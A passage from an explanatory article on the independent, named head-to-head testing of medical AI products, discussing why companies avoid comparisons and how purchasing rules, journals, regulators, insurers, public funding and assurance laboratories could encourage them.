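| The test is free and all hospitals treat silence as a bad sign | $100,000, $80,000, $60,000, $40,000 | $20,000 |
| The test costs each company $25,000 | $100,000, $80,000 | $60,000, $40,000, $20,000 |
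| The test is free, but half the hospitals pay $60,000 for any untested product | $100,000, $80,000, $60,000 | $40,000, $20,000 |

In the second row, the third company would keep $35,000 after paying for the test but would receive $40,000 if it stayed silent. In the third row, the fourth company receives an average of $45,000 by staying silent, because half the hospitals pay $60,000 and the other half pay $30,000. Taking the test would bring it only $40,000.

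Medical AI probably meets neither condition. Preparing and installing software for the London study took most companies months. Hospitals may not know that a comparison took place, and they can rarely find out which companies refused to join.

The theory also assumes that a company knows how good its product is, but a company can't be sure how its software will perform on another hospital's images. If buyers think a product is worth $60,000 and a test is equally likely to show that it's worth $80,000 or $40,000, the company takes a risk by being tested and gains nothing on average. If buyers based their estimate on flattering figures, the company should expect a loss. According to Fajtl and colleagues, companies' own studies typically give over-optimistic estimates. The companies with the most impressive published figures may therefore have the most to lose from an independent test.

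Finally, a company may be absent from a comparison for innocent reasons, such as missing a deadline or making software for a slightly different task. A hospital that sees only the absence cannot tell whether the company had such a reason or feared the result.

The Stockholm study fits the theory, because the only company that agreed to be named had the best product, but the American eye study does not. System G matched human graders in that study, and its maker had good reason to identify itself once the results were out, but apparently never did. The company may have been bound by a confidentiality agreement, or it may have thought too few buyers would care.

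### A proposal for open comparisons

In December 2025, Charles Cleland and eight colleagues proposed a standard procedure in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*:

1. Researchers define the task, the patients and the setting in which a health service would use the software.
2. They search systematically for every approved product whose official purpose fits that task.
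3. They assemble a large and representative set of cases that no developer has used. It must include enough of the most dangerous cases, also from groups with known poor health outcomes.
4. They decide in advance what sensitivity and specificity a product must reach, and register the study with all its planned outcomes, as researchers do for clinical trials.
5. They invite every eligible company on condition that it agrees to publication by name. They also publish the list of invited companies and their replies.
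6. They publish every result by name and repeat the test when new products or versions appear.

The fifth step is to publish each company's reply, so that a hospital can tell whether a company missing from the comparison declined or had a product that did not fit the task. The London study published its invitations but not each company's reply.

Setting the pass criterion before a test prevents arguments about which products passed. In London, two official criteria selected entirely different products, so anyone who prefers a particular company can now choose the criterion that favours it. If the screening programme had set a single criterion before the test, companies would also have known which threshold to submit.

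A public register of tests would let hospitals see which were unfinished. They could check, for example, whether Project AIR's two unpublished tests were still running. A register would also stop companies from quietly persuading researchers to drop an unwelcome outcome.

Several of the people who wrote the proposal, including Rudnicka and Adnan Tufail, also ran the London study, so they are recommending their own method and would be obvious candidates to repeat it. The steps are still sensible, and the greater weakness is that the procedure remains voluntary. Cleland and colleagues acknowledge the commercial risk to a company that already has favourable data, and suggest it would gain credibility and useful feedback in return. Those benefits would do little to attract a company whose mediocre software already sells well.

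### What companies can fairly object to

Apart from disputes over individual results, such as Epic's and UpToDate's, companies can raise three general objections that deserve an answer.

The first is cost. Each team of testers has its own technical requirements, so a company that joins several comparisons must prepare its software several times. For example, the London team wanted results as CSV tables, while the comparison of chest CT software in *Validation pipeline for machine learning algorithm assessment for multiple vendors* required XML. These costs are hardest for small companies to cover, because they have fewer customers to spread them over. If testers agreed on one format for each type of image, a company could prepare a container once and send it to all of them.

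Companies can also object that the results describe outdated software. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare* announced the London results on 26 November 2025, three and a half years after the first invitations. An update can change a product a great deal, as one did for the tuberculosis product CAD4TB. But old results are not always obsolete, since two products in the Sheffield study still had the same version numbers as when Project AIR tested them.

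Companies that do well in a comparison seem less worried about how old the results are. Oxipit, for example, presents the Project AIR study on its website. A fair rule would let any company have a new version tested on the same hidden cases, as long as the old and new results both stay public with their dates and version numbers.

The third objection is that one hospital may not be representative. Fajtl and colleagues respond that their screening centre is one of the largest in the NHS and serves one of the country's most diverse populations. This is a good answer for an English programme but a weak one for a clinic elsewhere, since three of the products tested in London ranked differently for sensitivity in Tanzania. Project AIR partly avoided this problem by using images from seven hospitals. A company can reasonably ask testers to report results for each site and each make of machine,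 but it has less reason to object to a test on a machine for which it sells its software.

### Purchasing rules and screening programmes

Buyers could put the most direct pressure on companies. Van Leeuwen and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, could imagine radiology departments making participation in open comparisons "a prerequisite for purchasing AI products".

The earlier example shows how such a rule would work. When the test costs $25,000, only two of the five companies take it. If hospitals refused to buy untested products, a company that skipped the test would earn nothing. The third and fourth companies would then take it, because they would still have $35,000 and $15,000 left after paying for it. The fifth would leave the market, since its product is worth less than the test costs.

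A single hospital can't make comparison routine, because most companies can afford to lose one customer. For many tasks, there is also no comparison for companies to join. A strict rule against buying untested products would shut out new companies until the next test. Groups of hospitals that buy together would have more influence, and they could give a new product a provisional contract that ends if the company declines the next test.

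Even a small hospital can ask each bidder which published comparisons its product has entered and which invitations it has declined. It can also negotiate the right to test the product and publish the results, which some standard licences restrict. Neither step costs much, and both would put companies that avoid comparison at a greater disadvantage.

National screening programmes have more leverage, because one decision can open or close a whole country's market. Cleland and colleagues call a contract with such a programme "a major financial win for any company" and want programmes to use that leverage. WHO's approval of tuberculosis software is the clearest precedent. Germany's new lung cancer screening programme, which makes software mandatory, could follow it.

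The main danger is that a programme picks one winner and the others give up. Rudnicka and colleagues hope that open testing will prevent monopolies, but that depends on the rule for selecting products. If every product above a preset standard may compete for contracts, a programme keeps several suppliers and can still bargain over the price. Testing also delays adoption, and if the software is as safe as human graders, each year of delay means another year of grading that people did not need to do. A programme can limit the delay by starting the test before it decides whether to adopt AI.

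### Journals that require names

Cleland and colleagues want journals to require studies to name the products they test. This would cost journals almost nothing. The closest precedent is clinical trial registration, which leading medical journals made a condition of publication in 2005.

Journals are still publishing studies that a naming rule would affect, such as the Stockholm study and *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, both from 2026.

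The best argument against the rule is that some studies would shrink or never happen. If both anonymous companies had withdrawn from the Stockholm study, readers would have learned that Aidoc's product was good, but not that others were much worse. That difference is the strongest reason to compare products. A single strict journal would also achieve little, because researchers could submit their papers elsewhere.

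Journals could begin with a milder rule, requiring anonymous comparisons to list every company the researchers invited and to state which ones asked for anonymity and whether they asked before or after seeing their results. The timing matters because a company that withholds its name after a bad result is hiding that result from buyers, while one that asked at the start may only have been cautious. Readers of the Stockholm paper cannot tell when the two companies asked.

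### Regulators in late 2026

None of the three main routes to market in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom requires companies to enter their products in a head-to-head comparison with current rivals.

In October 2025, US Deputy Health Secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary opposed a larger role for outside testers, writing that "we will not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. In June, the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman (2026) described a new programme that certifies how well healthcare organisations manage AI, but does not evaluate individual products. States may go further than the federal government. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) mentions state legislation with a pilot scheme for up to five independent organisations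 to assess AI models.

The British government is rewriting its rules for medical AI. An independent commission advising the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which oversees medical devices, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, it concluded that current regulation suits products that stay the same, while AI products may change rapidly and perform differently across settings. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) announced on 6 October that the government had accepted all 44 recommendations. The government promised first steps on each, but the announcement does not mention head-to-head tests.

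Some in the health service want the government to build the means for such tests. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* calls for benchmark datasets and national platforms that test algorithms independently. It adds that the commission's earlier summary of evidence recognised the need for better evaluation but did not propose such facilities.

European Union (EU) rules matter particularly for eye products. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues found 36 products for analysing eye images that were approved in the EU, Australia or the United States. Thirty-five had approval in the EU and three in the United States, so an EU requirement would apply to nearly all of these products. Seven of the 36 had no published evidence of their performance.

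A regulator could require companies to take part in a comparison without basing approval on how their products rank. It is reasonable to keep the ranking out of the approval decision, because the regulator has to decide whether a product is safe and does what its maker promises. The second-best product may be cheaper or work on older machines, and patients would lose if a regulator banned it for coming second.

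A searchable public database would be a much cheaper first step. Without one, Fajtl's team had to find companies by looking through earlier studies, asking colleagues and presenting the project at conferences. They started with 54 companies and identified 22 that seemed eligible. Cleland and colleagues consider the FDA's list the most advanced but say its search functions are limited. If every regulator published each product's purpose, current version and compatible machines, testers could save weeks of work and would be less likely to overlook a product.

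### Insurers and other payers

Van Leeuwen and colleagues also suggested that health insurers might base payment on comparisons. An insurer could pay for an AI reading only if the product had been independently tested, or pay more for products that reached a certain standard. Global health funders already do something similar for tuberculosis software by paying only for products on eligibility lists, though those lists do not always match comparison results.

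Tying payment to test results would influence even hospitals that ignore scientific papers, but it could easily reward the wrong thing. If an insurer paid for any product with a sensitivity above 90%, companies could lower their thresholds until their products qualified, and hospitals would have to deal with the extra false alarms. The insurer would also need to set a minimum specificity and check that hospitals used the tested threshold.

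Insurers also can't withhold payment for AI software where they don't pay for it separately, such as when a hospital receives a fixed fee for an X-ray and buys the AI out of its own budget. Purchasing rules work better in such systems.

### Public money for test sets

Governments and charities can make participation cheaper by paying for the data, the computers and the researchers. The NHS Transformation Directorate, the Health Foundation and the Wellcome Trust funded the London study, and the German government funded the development of FIND's platform for tuberculosis X-rays.

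In the earlier example, suppose public money reduces a company's testing cost from $25,000 to $5,000. The third company now does better by taking the test ($55,000 against $40,000), and so does the fourth ($35,000 against $30,000). The worst product stays out, but hospitals can again infer its value. Public funding can therefore achieve almost as much as a purchasing rule, but only if hospitals notice which products are missing. Otherwise, even making the test free will not be enough.

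Taxpayers may object to paying for research that helps companies sell products. The companies could pay instead, but a laboratory that depends on their fees has a reason to avoid results that would drive them away. As a compromise, companies could pay a fixed entry fee to a public body, which would choose and pay the testers.

Public funders also have to keep paying for benchmarks. A test set becomes less useful as hospitals replace their machines, and somebody must add new cases, protect them from leaks and run each new version of the software. Computing is a minor part of the expense once the data are ready and the software is installed.

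### One national laboratory or a test at every hospital?

Software that works in one hospital may fail in another. In 2024, Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said that anyone who wants to know whether their AI works must "validate it in the situation in which it's being used" (Axios, *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*, 2024). Järlevi and colleagues also recommend local validation.

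But local testing is expensive. If 100 hospitals each compared seven products, they would need 700 installations, while a central laboratory would need seven. Local tests are also often too small to tell similar products apart, because a hospital may see too few patients with the disease.

The most ambitious plan for central testing came from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), its leaders proposed a network of testing centres. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, they also considered government-run, commercial and local laboratories, and suggested starting with a small number.

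CHAI soon became much more ambitious. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, expected about 30 laboratories to be set up within the year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. In *Our goal*, CHAI promised to certify the laboratories and publish a report card for each model in a public registry.

In October 2024, Fierce Healthcare attended a meeting where about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay for the tests, and how poorer hospitals would get the results. They also discussed how laboratories should disclose conflicts of interest. The venture capital firm a16z argued that companies such as Google and Microsoft had too much influence in CHAI and could use it to control which start-ups reached the market.

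The plan collapsed in early 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had expected hospitals to want help testing products before buying them, but found they cared more about monitoring the ones they already had. One of the country's richest hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

A small part of the idea survived. In May 2025, CHAI announced a partnership in which the company BeeKeeperAI would test heart failure models from different developers on data from two medical schools, in New York and Atlanta. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* points out that the service could not test how a model would perform at a particular hospital. The American Heart Association is developing a similar but narrower laboratory for heart disease.

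CHAI's laboratories probably failed because they had no paying customers. CHAI tried to build them before anyone had committed to use them, whereas tuberculosis testing had organisations that needed the results for their own recommendations and purchases. The federal government's opposition can't explain the failure, because it began later that year, months after CHAI had given up the laboratories. O'Neill called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could put pressure on start-ups to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*.

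CHAI's experience also suggests that a national laboratory shouldn't rely on demand from hospitals. If even large hospitals won't pay for tests before they buy a product, the laboratory will need support from a purchasing rule, a screening programme or public money.

In the Moorfields announcement, Rudnicka proposes a different kind of central system for England, a national platform that would run approved algorithms for all screening centres. The centres would upload their photographs and receive the results in the patient's record. Because the software would already be installed, the operator could test each new version on a hidden archive before switching it on. However, every centre would depend on one platform, so a fault could stop screening across the country.

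A central test can also measure a product's accuracy on thousands of patients, leaving each hospital to check whether the product behaves the same way on its own machines. The simplest check is to compare how often the product flags X-rays, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Suppose a product flagged 15% of X-rays from similar patients in the central test. On 2,000 of the hospital's own X-rays, it should flag between about 13% and 17%. If it flags 40%, something is wrong with the images, the threshold or the match between the patients. This check would have revealed the effect of the British mammography upgrade that roughly tripled one product's recall rate.

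The hospital should also run the product on past patients with a confirmed diagnosis, because a normal flag rate does not prove that the product flags the right patients. A hundred patients would be too few to rank two good products, but enough to reveal a serious failure. Suppose a product with a sensitivity of 90% in the central test finds only 66 of the hospital's 100 patients, a gap like the one between machines in the Swiss mammography study. Its true sensitivity at the hospital is then very unlikely to be above 76%, so the hospital would know that the central result did not apply to its equipment. Small hospitals that cannot find a hundred such patients could pool their results with others that use the same machines.
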